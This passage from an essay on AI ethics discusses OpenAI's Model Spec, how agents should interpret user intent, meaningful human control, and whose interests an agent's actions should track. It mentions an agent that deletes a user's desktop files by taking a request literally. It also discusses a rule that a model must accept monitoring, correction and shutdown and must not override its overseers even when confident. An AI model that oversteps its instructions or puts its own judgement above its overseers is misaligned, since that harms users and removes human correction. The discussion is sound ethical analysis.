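The user's values are not always clear either. An earlier version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to "clean up my desktop" and loses every file on it because the agent takes the request literally and ignores its purpose.

The opposite mistake is to follow a supposed purpose and ignore the user's words. According to a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" substitutes its own judgement for the person's. If a user asks GPT to send an angry email, GPT may point out that the user might regret it, but it should not treat its prediction of regret as a decision the user has already made.

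In another of OpenAI's examples, a user who once asked GPT to stop them from ordering sweets on impulse now asks it to order a chocolate lava cake. GPT should ask whether the user means this as an exception or would rather wait a while, because ordering at once would ignore the earlier request and refusing outright would give it too much weight. OpenAI also wants an agent that pays invoices automatically to check with the user if a supplier's bank details have changed, according to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026). Preferences that GPT infers from context may never override an explicit instruction of equal or higher rank.

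These rules fit the case of the two women well. A system that followed them would lay out the trade-off and let each woman decide, without assuming that a cancer patient wants the longest possible survival or that a mother will put a wedding first. But Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and give little guidance on hard cases. In the lava cake example, a short question settles the matter and nobody else has anything at stake.

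### Why OpenAI does not let the model decide

OpenAI rejects the alternative of training an agent to weigh everyone's interests and do whatever is best overall. *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes benefiting humanity as the company's own goal, which it does not want its models to pursue autonomously. If models obeyed only the instructions they judged good for society, OpenAI would in effect be deciding moral questions for all its users.

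This is a good reason to keep the list of absolute rules short, but it does not make the company neutral. OpenAI makes a moral judgement both when it chooses those rules and when it lets users authorise some harms to strangers. *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) found that developers around the world have begun to publish model specs with little independent guidance on how to write them. For now, the companies largely decide for themselves how to weigh the interests of people who have never used their products.

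OpenAI also denies GPT the freedom that Shany and Shereshevsky value in soldiers. Under a new root-level rule, GPT must cooperate when authorised people monitor, correct or stop it. It can object through proper channels, but it may not put its own judgement above their legitimate decisions, even when it is confident. There is a good safety reason for this, since a system that can disobey for good reasons can also disobey for bad ones. But it means that mercy and second thoughts have to come from people, and nobody may be present when an agent works for hours between approval checkpoints.

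All of this describes what OpenAI is aiming for. The company acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec.

### Whose reasons tracking should follow

Tracking requires a system to respond to the relevant human moral reasons. The same behaviour can pass or fail this test depending on whose reasons count as relevant.

| What the system does | Whose reasons it tracks | Whose reasons it fails to track |
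|---|---|---|
| A weapon attacks every lawful target in its area | The commander's | Those of a soldier who would have spared one of them |
| A program ranks survival above comfort | The first woman's | The second woman's |
| An agent reserves twenty appointments | The user's | Those of the patients who wait longer |

The simplest solution is to count the reasons of whoever directs the system. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do something like this when they treat a commander's deliberate unlawful attack as under meaningful human control. This approach makes it easy to identify who was in control and should answer for the result. But requiring meaningful human control would then not protect people from a user with bad or merely selfish aims, so other rules would have to protect them.

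For cars, the same philosophers look mainly to traffic law and the shared conventions of the road. This works well where strangers have to coordinate, because everyone has the same expectations, but it doesn't help in choosing between options that the rules permit. Treatments A and B are both lawful and medically acceptable, just as the law would have allowed Orwell to shoot or not shoot.

McDougall argues that the system should follow the values of the person affected. This suits medicine because a treatment mostly affects the patient, who can usually say what she wants. It is much harder to apply to the booking agent, because the affected patients want the same appointments and nobody knows who they are.

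A ranking like OpenAI's can handle conflicts between parties, and publishing it lets outsiders criticise it. Its weakness is that it ranks people by their authority to give instructions, not by how much they stand to lose. It lets the user who wants a slightly earlier appointment direct the agent, but not a patient with a suspicious mole who loses a place.

It seems better to decide whose reasons count by who bears the consequences. If the consequences fall almost entirely on one competent adult, as with the choice of cancer treatment or the lava cake, that person's reasons should prevail. If they fall on strangers, the user's permission isn't enough, because the user has no right to give up other people's interests. The strangers can't approve each action either, so someone has to represent them when the agent's limits are set. In the booking case, the clinics could insist that the company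 behind the agent limit each patient to one appointment at a time, and the company could set that rule at the developer level, where the user could not override it.
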